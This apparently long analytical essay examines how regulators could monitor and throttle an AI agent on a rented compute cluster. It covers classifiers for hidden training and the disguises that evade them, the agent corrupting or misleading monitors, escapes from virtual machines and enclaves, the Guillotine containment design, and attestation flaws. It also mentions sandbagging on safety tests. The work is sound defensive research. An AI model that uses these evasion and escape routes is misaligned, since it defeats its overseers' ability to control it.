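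Inputs and outputs are the natural evidence for rules about conduct, such as which machines the agent may contact, but they are also the evidence the agent can control most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and their limits poorly understood. Activations might reveal an intention that isn't visible in the output, but a regulator can't interpret them until somebody trains a detector to do so.

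### Recognising hidden training

The rule on the rented cluster forbids the agent from training other models, so the monitor has to recognise training. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified it with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, from measures such as power consumption, network bandwidth and the activity of the chips' cores. The users in those tests were cooperative, and in April 2026 Ansari knew of no systematic test against people trying to hide their training. Two studies have since partly filled that gap.

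*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use, sampled once a second. Collecting them adds almost no overhead. More detailed measurement can add far more. The paper cites WAVE, a system that identifies types of inference from finer counters but makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

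Over five rounds, they alternated between devising ways to disguise training and improving the classifier, and ended with 20 families of disguise. The classifier's overall accuracy was 98.2 per cent. In a harder test, they trained the classifier without one family and then tested it on that family. Average accuracy fell to 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when they included disguises that exploited knowledge of the classifier. Accuracy was below 90 per cent for five of the 20 families, and ranged from 43 to 87 per cent on the most difficult workloads. The worst case matters more than the average for a throttle, because an agent that finds a working disguise can keep using it.

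Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can tamper with the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) drops that assumption, because software under the operator's control could invent readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current in five-second samples. A classifier used these recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data.

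Unlike inference, training updates the model's parameters at the end of each step, which gives it a recognisable pattern. Memory speed, not arithmetic, probably limits this update, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A classifier trained on three of them caught the fourth at least 99 per cent of the time, except when the fourth was a light form of training diluted with ordinary inference, which it caught only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The improvement is encouraging, but they wrote the rule for that disguise, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would catch a new one. They also tested only one chip. A regulator would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

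These results apply directly to an AI in one respect. Rahman and Tajdari's first type of evader is a cloud customer who writes the programs but does not control the host, and the agent on the cluster is in the same position. But people devised all the disguises in both studies, and an AI agent could try many more. Petrie and Aarne point out that an adversary who doesn't mind discovery can keep modifying a forbidden workload until the classifier passes it. A throttle makes this easier because the speed of the chips reveals the verdict. If a slowed chip regained its speed at the next good verdict, the agent could make up to 144 attempts a day. On the cluster, however, a slowed chip stays slow until somebody investigates, so each failed attempt deprives the agent of computing power.

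That same policy makes false alarms damaging. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of non-training work as training. At 144 checks a day, that rate would mean four or five false alarms daily for an agent that never broke the rule, if each check were independent. A regulator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for classifying work as training, but the classifier would then miss more training.

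### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The guarantee processor, sealed into the same enclosure as the AI chip, would make the readings harder to forge. It could monitor the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, counters and power use. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to redo the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could recompute random samples of the chip's results to check them.

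In the stronger version of the design, the guarantee processor works as an interlock on the data path. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through it or through a buffer it can read. Nobody has to trust the chip's internal workings, because the chip can't receive work by any other route. The interlock also encrypts what leaves the chip and controls which other chips can decrypt it, so it has a reliable record of which chips are in the cluster.

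Petrie and Aarne favour building the interlock into the network card, which operators can replace without a new chip design. They estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic would take the equivalent of about 0.5 per cent of its computing power for the wider network, 3 per cent for the faster links between neighbouring chips, and 11 per cent for the chip's memory.

In their worked example, the device would certify the total number of operations performed across many chips. Each interlock keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced its data, with an operation count for each, and attaches the list to whatever it sends. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. Separate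 entries give the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would be only about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still hide the results of an earlier training run in data brought in from outside. The interlock could therefore delay outside data or require an auditor to approve it. If each run is limited to 10²⁶ operations and outside data is delayed by three months, reaching 10²⁷ by restarting from saved results would take at least 30 months.

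More ambitious certificates might state that no reinforcement learning took place, or that a model went through a required safety test. For these, Petrie and Aarne recommend that developers declare each operation as it happens while the guarantee processor checks the declarations, an approach that still needs significant research. The processor could certify a test score, but even with better hardware, a low score would not prove that the model lacked the tested ability, because the model might have been trained to underperform. Petrie and colleagues describe making tests robust against such models as a very difficult open problem.

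Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts are easy to add to existing machines. If chip makers have to build them in, the new chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. The design goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks out of reach, since in April 2026 Ansari still rated the idea as requiring R&D.

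### Corrupting the monitor and misleading it

An agent corrupts the monitor if it changes the monitor's code, readings or verdict. It misleads the monitor if it tampers with none of these but behaves so that accurate readings produce the wrong verdict. Enclosures, interlocks and signed readings protect only against corruption. If a classifier mistakes disguised training for inference, its wrong verdict will still carry a valid signature, even if the classifier is perfectly protected from tampering.

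An agent may be able to mislead a monitor even without disguising its actions. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, including ones "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent that finds another way defeats the rule's purpose even though every component of the monitor works as designed.

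Protecting the readings is still worthwhile because evasion then slows the forbidden work, whereas forging a reading need not slow it at all. Against Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, the evader had to change the work itself, and the four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. But that leaves 31 to 72 per cent of the original speed, compared with 20 per cent under the throttle Ma and Forzani simulated. An agent that expected its disguise to hold would therefore prefer disguised training to open training under that throttle.

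### When the verdict comes from a learned detector

Enforcing rules that call for judgement, such as a ban on helping with cyberattacks, requires a trained detector. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The Guillotine hypervisor also relies on a misbehaviour detector. Petrie and Aarne suggest running a language model locally to review the chip's logs, so that the operator's secrets stay on the premises.

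The detector then becomes part of the trusted computing base, though nobody can check it completely. Schneider's theorem still applies, but the rule that the monitor enforces is now "the agent never continues after the detector raises an alarm". How close that comes to "the agent never helps with a cyberattack" depends on the detector's training, and engineers can only estimate it by testing. The estimate may not hold once the agent does things the tests did not cover. Detection may also be getting harder, since AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

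If the detector is a language model that reads the agent's output, the agent can also influence the verdict without touching the hardware. The agent writes much of the evidence and may choose its words to suit the detector. METR's AI readers had a related weakness, tending to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. A more capable detector may be harder to fool, but it may not behave as intended itself. Using a copy of the governed model as the detector seems especially risky, because the two would probably share blind spots.

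Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the logs and running improved detectors on them later, so an evader has to fool future detectors as well as the current one. Like other delayed evidence, this deters a company more than an agent that may finish its task before anyone detects the evasion.

A regulator can limit the damage by combining a learned detector with simpler checks. Schneider showed that several monitors running together enforce all their rules, because any one of them can stop the program. If the detector misses a violation, the operation cap still applies. Combining detectors can also cause more false alarms. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 3 per cent of honest work could together wrongly flag up to 6 per cent.

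## Separating the monitor from the AI it watches

The cheapest place on the rented cluster to run a monitor that reads the agent's work is a machine the agent already uses. The agent and the monitor would then share a processor, memory and a hypervisor, and the agent could try to reach the monitor through any of them. How well an enclave would protect the throttle's monitor depends on whether the agent is a guest on the machine or administers it.

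### What enclaves protect

AMD built up its protection against a hostile hypervisor in stages. The first version, SEV, encrypted a virtual machine's memory, so a hypervisor that read it got only encrypted bytes. In 2017 AMD added encryption for the registers, which hold the values a processor is working on. A hypervisor could still do harm without reading anything, for example by replacing encrypted data with an older copy. The current version, SEV-SNP, therefore adds what AMD calls strong memory integrity protection, which relies on a table in memory that records the owner of each memory page and the owner's permissions.

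SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX do not guarantee that a protected workload will run. Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) point out in *HECKLER* that the untrusted hypervisor still manages the machine's resources under both. The hypervisor also controls interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle something else, and their attack used that control to break into protected virtual machines.

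A throttle depends heavily on who controls the computing resources. If the cloud provider runs the host and the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, the provider can still slow or stop the agent without reading its memory. If the agent administers the host and the monitor runs in the confidential virtual machine, the agent can deny the monitor processor time, and the monitor then produces no verdicts. This would defeat a throttle that waits for an order to slow down, but not the one on the rented cluster.

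An enclave also can't guarantee that information from outside it is accurate. If the monitor runs in an enclave but gets its counter readings from driver software that the agent controls, the agent could falsify the readings, and the monitor would process them correctly and sign the result. To prevent this, the chip would have to sign its own readings or send them over a link that the agent can't alter.

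The company that rents the cluster may want to run the agent itself in a confidential virtual machine, which would hide the agent's memory from a monitor on the provider's host. An optional feature of SEV-SNP could help by dividing one confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels, with the monitor at the highest level and the agent at a lower one. The monitor could then read the agent's memory, but the provider couldn't read the memory of either. The regulator would need to verify, through remote attestation, that the company had set the machine up this way.

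### Three positions for the AI

A text-only model, which runs no code, is in the least dangerous position. It produces output, and software that people wrote decides what to do with it. Such a model can mislead a detector or persuade an employee, but it can't control which instructions a processor executes, so it can't carry out the attacks on memory and processors described below. If a flaw in the surrounding software caused the model's output to run as a program, however, the model would no longer be text-only and might be able to carry out those attacks.

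A guest agent writes and runs programs inside a virtual machine, as the agent on the rented cluster does. It may well have root access, meaning full control, inside its own virtual machine, but it remains a guest as long as the hypervisor confines it. Ordinary virtualisation protects the monitor from a guest agent. Running the monitor in an enclave adds a second barrier, because the monitor's memory would be encrypted even if the agent broke out onto the host.

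An AI agent with administrator access controls the hypervisor, and perhaps the firmware that starts the machine. Enclave designers assume that a malicious cloud provider has the same control, so their threat model applies here almost unchanged. If the agent and the monitor share a machine, the enclave is the only technical barrier between them.

An agent's position can also change. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 started in sandboxes, and some ended up with administrator credentials for a research cluster. A regulator who licenses a guest agent to run for weeks should probably ask what would still protect the monitor if the agent became an administrator.

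### Confidential computing on AI chips

The agent's heaviest computing runs on AI chips (GPUs), which an enclave on the main processor doesn't protect. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. On the H100, it encrypts the data and commands that pass between the main processor and the GPU. It doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory, which access controls protect instead, or data sent over NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring GPUs.

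Several papers on chip governance accordingly describe protection across multiple GPUs as missing. That is out of date for Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server whose eight B200 GPUs encrypted their traffic over NVLink, working with a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. But all eight GPUs were in one machine. The study didn't measure traffic between machines, which Asad and Grunseid consider structurally harder to handle in this mode, and the largest training runs need many machines. It also took the security of the protection for granted and measured only what it costs:

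| Work on Blackwell GPUs | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with patched and well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Inference with unpatched or badly configured software | 30–40% |

Confidential mode doesn't slow the GPU's arithmetic, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Each command sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates one step of text generation and sends the GPU about 181 commands. When the program sent them one by one, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When it sent them as a single bundle, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Training slows down more because the GPUs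 constantly exchange results over the encrypted links.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low slowdown figures. Still, each comparison used the same machine and changed only the protection, and they cite Nvidia as reporting a similarly small slowdown for inference. A slowdown this small is a weak reason for an operator to refuse confidential mode for inference, though an operator that trains models has a stronger reason.

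The loss of information may matter more to a monitor than the loss of speed. In confidential mode, Nvidia disables detailed profiling of the GPU's work and restricts its fine-grained timers, because an attacker could use either to learn secrets. A monitor that relied on these measurements would lose them too. Coarser readings remain available but can mislead. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier jobs sometimes left a GPU reporting 100 per cent utilisation, with higher power use and lower throughput, until they restarted the system. A monitor that trusted such readings could throttle a compliant agent. Confidential mode doesn't increase the energy the GPU uses, so an external power probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's might still work, but it would need testing against the altered timing.

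### What software attacks have broken

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections using software alone. The table lists the access an AI would need for each of six attacks. A text-only model could not carry out any of them.

| Attack | Position and access needed | Protection lost | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Guest agent: code running on the same Intel processor | Secrecy of SGX enclaves; in a related variant, of host memory | Processor and system software updates |
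| Plundervolt (2019) | Administrator agent: control of the processor's voltage | Correct computation inside SGX enclaves | Updates that lock the voltage setting |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | Guest agent: an ordinary program on the GPU | Error correction in GPU memory, and through it control of the host | Memory isolation limits the damage; a full repair needs new hardware |
| CVE-2026-99312 (November 2026) | Guest agent: root access in a virtual machine on certain AMD hosts | Separation of guest from host memory | Update the host, or turn off nested virtualisation |
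| Mior (November 2026) | Administrator agent: control of the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and an attached device | Secrecy and integrity of SEV-SNP virtual machines, and trust in their attestation reports | Firmware updates |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Administrator agent: control of the hypervisor | Secrecy of SEV-SNP virtual machines | Processor and firmware updates |

#### From guest to host

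The attacks that matter most for the rented cluster start from a guest. CVE-2026-99312 is a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers at Terra Security used it to read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory from inside a virtual machine they had rented from the cloud provider DigitalOcean. They also changed 32 bytes of the host's core software on a server of their own.

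An agent that can read or change the host's memory could defeat a throttle whose monitor runs on that host. It might alter the monitor or, with read access alone, find the key that signs the monitor's verdicts. The key would be safer on a separate device.

The flaw affects only AMD hosts with nested virtualisation, a feature that lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Many of the cloud providers the researchers surveyed were safe because they had never enabled it on AMD machines. Those responsible for the software disagreed about the flaw's severity. DigitalOcean treated it as critical and patched its hosts without customers having to do anything. The Linux kernel's security team scored it 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave it a preliminary score of 5.6 and expected it only to crash machines, although the researchers had already shown that it could do more. The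 Hacker News found no reports of the flaw being used outside research.

The November disclosure was the third of its kind in three months. In September, The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) described a flaw on machines with ARM processors that also depended on nested virtualisation. In October came PwnEscape, which let a guest read host memory in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a web hosting company. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Anyone can inspect KVM's code, yet the November flaw went unnoticed for almost four years after developers introduced it in 2022 while fixing a different security problem.

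GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack from the University of Toronto, starts on the GPU. It reads some memory cells so intensively that neighbouring cells change their contents. Nvidia had advised users to turn on error correction against earlier attacks of this kind. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the new attack overwhelms the correction on four workstation cards, and that an unprivileged program can then take control of the host on all four. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) mentions a demonstrated takeover on only one of them, the A6000.

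It is unclear how far this reaches into AI data centres. Their chips mostly use a different kind of memory, HBM, in which the researchers found no changed bits. According to a report relayed by The Next Web, the paper still considers a takeover possible on the A100, an older data-centre chip with the same class of error correction. Nvidia recommends combining error correction with a hardware barrier that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, according to a reply that OSG (2026), a network of research computing sites, passed on to its members. Nvidia says this barrier can block or substantially limit the route to the host if administrators configure it properly. It also advises customers who need more assurance to use its data-centre products. The researchers say a complete repair requires new hardware, and they advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust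 each other. Similarly, if a throttle's monitor uses a language model as its detector, that model shouldn't run on the agent's GPU.

#### From host to enclave

The Mior and Skyfall attacks require the access an administrator agent would have. Mior, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, interferes with the start-up of SEV-SNP and leaves part of the page-ownership table unprotected. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers could then read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine, and that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. They could also make a malicious virtual machine attest that it was running harmless software. Mior would therefore remove all the protection a monitor gained from running in an SEV-SNP virtual machine.

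*Mior* (2026) demonstrates the attack on a single processor model and suggests that two earlier generations may also be affected. It notes that the attack gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary virtual machines, which already have to trust the host. The paper classes the attack as software-only, but it requires modified start-up firmware as well as control of the hypervisor. An administrator agent might not have permission to change firmware, and a provider can withhold that permission without hindering the agent's work much.

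The Skyfall attack requires less access and yields less. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google used control of the hypervisor to recover a confidential virtual machine's register contents and a disk-encryption key. They altered the test machine to make the key recovery easier to demonstrate, though they say a real attacker could do it without that change. *SKYFALL* also reports leaks from two of the processor's own protected areas. Even read-only access would be serious for a throttle if it exposed the monitor's signing key.

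AMD lists updates for both attacks dated 12 August, three months before the attacks became widely known. Customers get the updates through server makers. AMD planned to send those makers the remaining firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. A regulator who relied on these enclaves would need to know which machines had received the updates.

Earlier attacks suggest that more flaws like Mior will turn up. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes an ETH Zurich attack from October 2025 on the start-up of the same table. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers another, from April 2026. AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior, which is a separate flaw. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues broke SEV-SNP's integrity protection through a different part of the processor. The problem also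 extends to Intel. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports critical flaws in the software for Intel's TDX among the November disclosures. Some other attacks also require physical access to the machine, such as DDRop, which needs a device added to the server's memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Human researchers found most or all of these flaws, working with test machines they could break and restart as often as they liked. An agent on a rented cluster may have only the machine it runs on, where a failed attempt can crash its own work or alert the provider. But it has weeks of uninterrupted time, and agents of the kind OpenAI tested in July 2026 are skilled at exploiting software flaws. The access requirements in the table are the same for an AI as for a person, but their odds of success are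 much harder to compare.

#### When the throttle's own controls are the weakness

Intel let administrators adjust the processor's voltage from software, mainly to save power or reduce heat. Plundervolt showed that an administrator could use this legitimate feature to cause errors in an enclave's computations while the enclave's memory stayed encrypted. Intel responded with updates that lock the setting.

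A throttle may also work through power management, by lowering a chip's clock speed or power limit. Its designer can't simply lock the controls, as Intel did, because the throttle needs them. The controls would have to accept commands only from the throttle's protected circuit. They should also reject any combination of settings that might make the chip miscalculate, even when the command is genuine. Otherwise an agent that reached the controls could restore its speed or, if the monitor ran on the same chip, perhaps even corrupt the monitor's calculations.

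### Guillotine, a design for a hostile model

All the protections so far depend on keeping two parties apart on shared hardware. Mickens and colleagues assume that the guest is an AI model that studies its container to find a way out, and conclude that the model and hypervisor should share as little hardware as possible.

Part of the concern is side channels. Modern processors keep traces of recent work in caches and other internal structures, and a guest can sometimes use these to deduce what the hypervisor has been doing. Root (2025), in *Virtual-machine escape*, describes an ETH Zurich side-channel attack on AMD and some older Intel processors, in which researchers with access to a single virtual machine stole data that only the server's administrator should have had. Flushing or partitioning the shared structures can help, but someone must first identify all of them.

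In Guillotine, the hypervisor runs on its own processor cores, with its own memory and caches. The model's cores have no physical connection to that memory, but hypervisor cores can use private connections to pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. The flaw CVE-2026-99312 corrupted the tables that separate guest memory from host memory. Guillotine doesn't need such tables, so a flaw like that would have no obvious equivalent here.

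The model can reach the outside world only through interfaces that Mickens and colleagues call ports. To use a network card, a disk or a GPU, it writes a request into a small region of shared memory, and a hypervisor core examines the request before passing it on. This nearly meets Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked. The hypervisor would also be simpler than a conventional one, and Mickens and colleagues want its developers to verify it formally.

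When a detector raises an alarm, the hypervisor can move the model to a stricter isolation level. There are six:

1. Standard: the model may use its ports, subject to the ordinary checks.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or logs more of what it does.
3. Severed: the hypervisor closes every port but keeps the model's cores powered, so that it can examine their memory.
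4. Offline: all cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables in a way that staff can reverse.
5. Decapitation: the system damages the cables, so that staff have to replace them before the model can run again.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware.

The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but can't relax it. Relaxing it takes the agreement of five out of seven human administrators, while any three can order a stricter level. A model would therefore have to persuade five administrators to get its isolation relaxed. It would also have to persuade five to stop them from ordering a stricter level, because with fewer, at least three would remain who could order it. The hypervisor cores and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving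 them, so a model that interrupted the signals would shut itself down.

None of the six levels merely slows the model. A compliance throttle could be added between standard and probation, where the hypervisor would delay the model's requests to the GPU while the verdict is bad. Every request already passes through a hypervisor core, so the agent would have no separate path around the delay.

Guillotine still has gaps as a way to contain the agent on the rented cluster. The hypervisor stops the model's cores from creating new executable code, to prevent the model from improving itself while it runs, but a software agent constantly writes and runs new programs. It would have to run many of them on other machines, reached through ports, and those machines would need monitoring too. Guillotine hypervisors also refuse connections from one another, so that models can't cooperate. Taken literally,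 this rule would seem to prevent a single large model from running across several protected machines.

The GPU is another weak spot. GPUs do most of a model's computing, but Mickens and colleagues treat them mostly as devices behind a port, while describing in detail how to separate processor cores. GPUThor shows why GPU isolation needs more work, because a program on a GPU reached the host's memory through the card itself. A finished design would have to ensure the GPU has no physical path to the hypervisor's memory.

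Nobody has published a working version of Guillotine, and the 2025 paper contains no prototype or performance measurements. Mickens and colleagues accept that the system would make models more expensive to run, and suggest that the law could compensate operators by reducing their liability. Every automatic response to misbehaviour depends on a detector, which they leave to others to develop.

The Blackwell measurements give a rough idea of how much Guillotine could slow a model down. If its checks delayed each GPU request by about as much as Nvidia's encryption does, and the software sent its requests one by one, generating text could take more than twice as long. Bundling requests would reduce the slowdown to a few per cent, as it did for Asad and Grunseid. But the hypervisor would then have to check a large bundle of operations at once, and a thorough check might use up the time that bundling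 saved. The hypervisor cores also take up space and power without doing any of the model's work.

A cloud provider can get some of this separation with equipment it already has. It can run the monitor on a separate server, give the agent's company whole GPUs instead of shares, turn off nested virtualisation, and keep the passwords for its management system away from the agent. An attack that only exposes the memory of the agent's machine would then not reach the monitor. But the monitor would still depend on readings sent from that machine, and an agent that took over the host could try to falsify them before they left.

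## What remote attestation proves and what it leaves open

Once the monitor moves to its own server, the regulator can't tell from a distance whether that server is running the approved monitor or a version someone has altered to approve everything. Remote attestation addresses this by having the server's hardware sign a report of the software it loaded, which a distant party checks before trusting any verdicts.

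### One round of attestation

RFC 9334, the RATS architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, names the roles in remote attestation. The attester is the machine that has to prove what it is running. On the rented cluster, the attesters are the monitor's server and the AI chips whose counters it reads. The verifier, which the regulator could run, checks the proof. The relying party, here the control circuit that sets the chips' speed, acts on the verifier's conclusion. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the attester's keys. A reference value provider supplies the measurements of approved software. Each measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software before the machine loads it.

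One round for the monitor's server could go as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a number that it uses only once.
2. The server's security hardware signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce. The monitor can fill in a short field of its own, for example with the fingerprint of the key it uses to sign verdicts.
3. The verifier checks the nonce, the signature, and the certificates that link the signing key to the chip maker.
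4. The verifier compares the measurements with the approved values.
5. If everything matches, the control circuit accepts verdicts signed with the monitor's key.

*SinClave* (2023) explains that the nonce guarantees the report is fresh. Without the nonce, the server could answer with an old report made while it was still running the approved monitor.

Nvidia's H100 shows what the third and fourth steps involve. Nvidia publishes few details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the process by intercepting the software that carries it out. The process relies on a chain of five certificates, each a signed statement about who holds a key. The attestation certificate contains the key that verifies the report. The device identity certificate belongs to one particular chip and depends on a secret that Nvidia fused into the chip at manufacture. Above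 these are a provisioner certificate, a model certificate and Nvidia's root certificate.

The GPU supplies the first two certificates, and its driver software supplies the other three. Because an attacker might have altered the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It then verifies the signatures and uses an online Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Next it requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records of components such as firmware and configuration. The verifier downloads signed files of approved values from Nvidia and compares them with the records. If every check succeeds, the user can set the GPU to its "ready" state.

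This procedure protects the customer, but a throttle would need to protect the regulator. The verifier runs inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, where the agent may well have root access, and the customer decides whether to proceed. A regulator would have to run a verifier outside the agent's reach and make the chips' speed depend on the result. Even then, a perfect report would show only that a genuine H100 is running Nvidia's firmware in an approved configuration, not whether the agent is using the chip for permitted work or forbidden training.

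### Software that changes after the check

Attestation lets the owner of a workload verify its initial state, according to *SoK* (2025), a study of trust in confidential virtual machines. If an intruder changes the running program an hour later, the measurement from start-up stays the same. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Requesting attestation more often doesn't solve it, because a new nonce proves that the signature is new, but the server may be signing a measurement it recorded three weeks ago.

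*A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) demonstrated the problem on small connected devices such as sensors. DICE, a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, starts a device's firmware in layers and measures each one. The device derives its attestation key from these measurements and a secret in the chip. Altered firmware should therefore produce a different key, which the verifier will reject.

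The attack needed a network connection to the device, a copy of its firmware, and a memory-handling bug in the approved firmware. Hristozov and colleagues planted the bug themselves for the demonstration. After the attack, the device carried permanent malware and still passed attestation, even after a restart. The protection failed because the firmware layer with the bug also had access to the attestation key. The proposed repairs are firmware updates, secure boot (which refuses to start unsigned firmware), and additional inputs when the device derives its key.

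The same attack would be harder on a data-centre server. Hristozov and colleagues cite a survey of 20 operating systems for very small devices. Only three prevented data from running as code, and none randomised the layout of memory. Servers normally do both. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found evidence that only a dedicated security processor can use the fused identity key. But the underlying problem affects any machine that measures its software only when loading it, and an agent that runs for weeks has a long time after the check to find a bug.

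Some designs for small devices measure the memory again on request. One of them, VRASED, also prevents any change to the memory during the measurement. *ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) uses VRASED as a building block. These checks catch malware that is present during a check, but not malware that arrives after one check and removes itself before the next.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

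A verifier also needs to know which machine it is talking to. Most internet connections establish this with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In the opening exchange, called the handshake, the server presents a certificate for its name and the two sides agree on encryption keys. The certificate establishes whose server it is. Attested TLS is meant to combine this with attestation, which establishes what software the server runs. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that both checks must apply to the same endpoint, because a valid identity from one machine and valid evidence from another are not enough.

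*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF standard fail to establish the server's identity. In both designs, the server sends attestation evidence in place of its usual certificate, but the measurements don't include the server's name, according to slides from a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference. An attacker can therefore divert a connection from the intended data centre to a machine in another, and the client will accept it.

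To carry out a diversion attack, an attacker needs control of the network and the attestation key of one compromised machine. According to IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the machine can be anywhere in the world, and the attacker might get its key through a flaw such as Foreshadow. A cloud provider that patches all its own servers could therefore still be exposed by someone else's unpatched machine.

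Repairing diversion leaves a related problem, the relay attack, in which the client receives genuine evidence from the right machine but its encrypted connection ends at the attacker's. Sardar studied this with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, starting from a protocol in which diversion was already fixed. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, summarise the results. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, to test seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection:

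- the client's TLS nonce
- the client's attestation nonce
- a value that both sides derive early in the handshake
- the server's public key
- three combinations of the last three items

All seven failed. The server sends its evidence during the handshake, before the two sides derive the final keys for their data, so the evidence can't cover those keys. To exploit this, an attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists physical access, side channels and transient-execution attacks (the family that includes Foreshadow) as ways to extract it.

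The flaw affected several products and prototypes:

| Implementation | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 affected; developers report a repair |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Versions before 1.16.0 affected |
| Meta's Private Processing, used for WhatsApp | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues |
| Prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body | Archived in July |
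| Privasys's TLS libraries | Moved to attestation after the handshake |

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also list Contrast as still vulnerable, but OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), a security notice from late September, limits the problem to older versions. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes a redesign for Cocos AI that ties the evidence more closely to the session. The Cocos AI project published two more critical advisories about its attested TLS in August. In a talk with the same title as the diversion paper, Sardar adds that the security company Trail of Bits missed the relay flaw in an extensive review of Meta's system.

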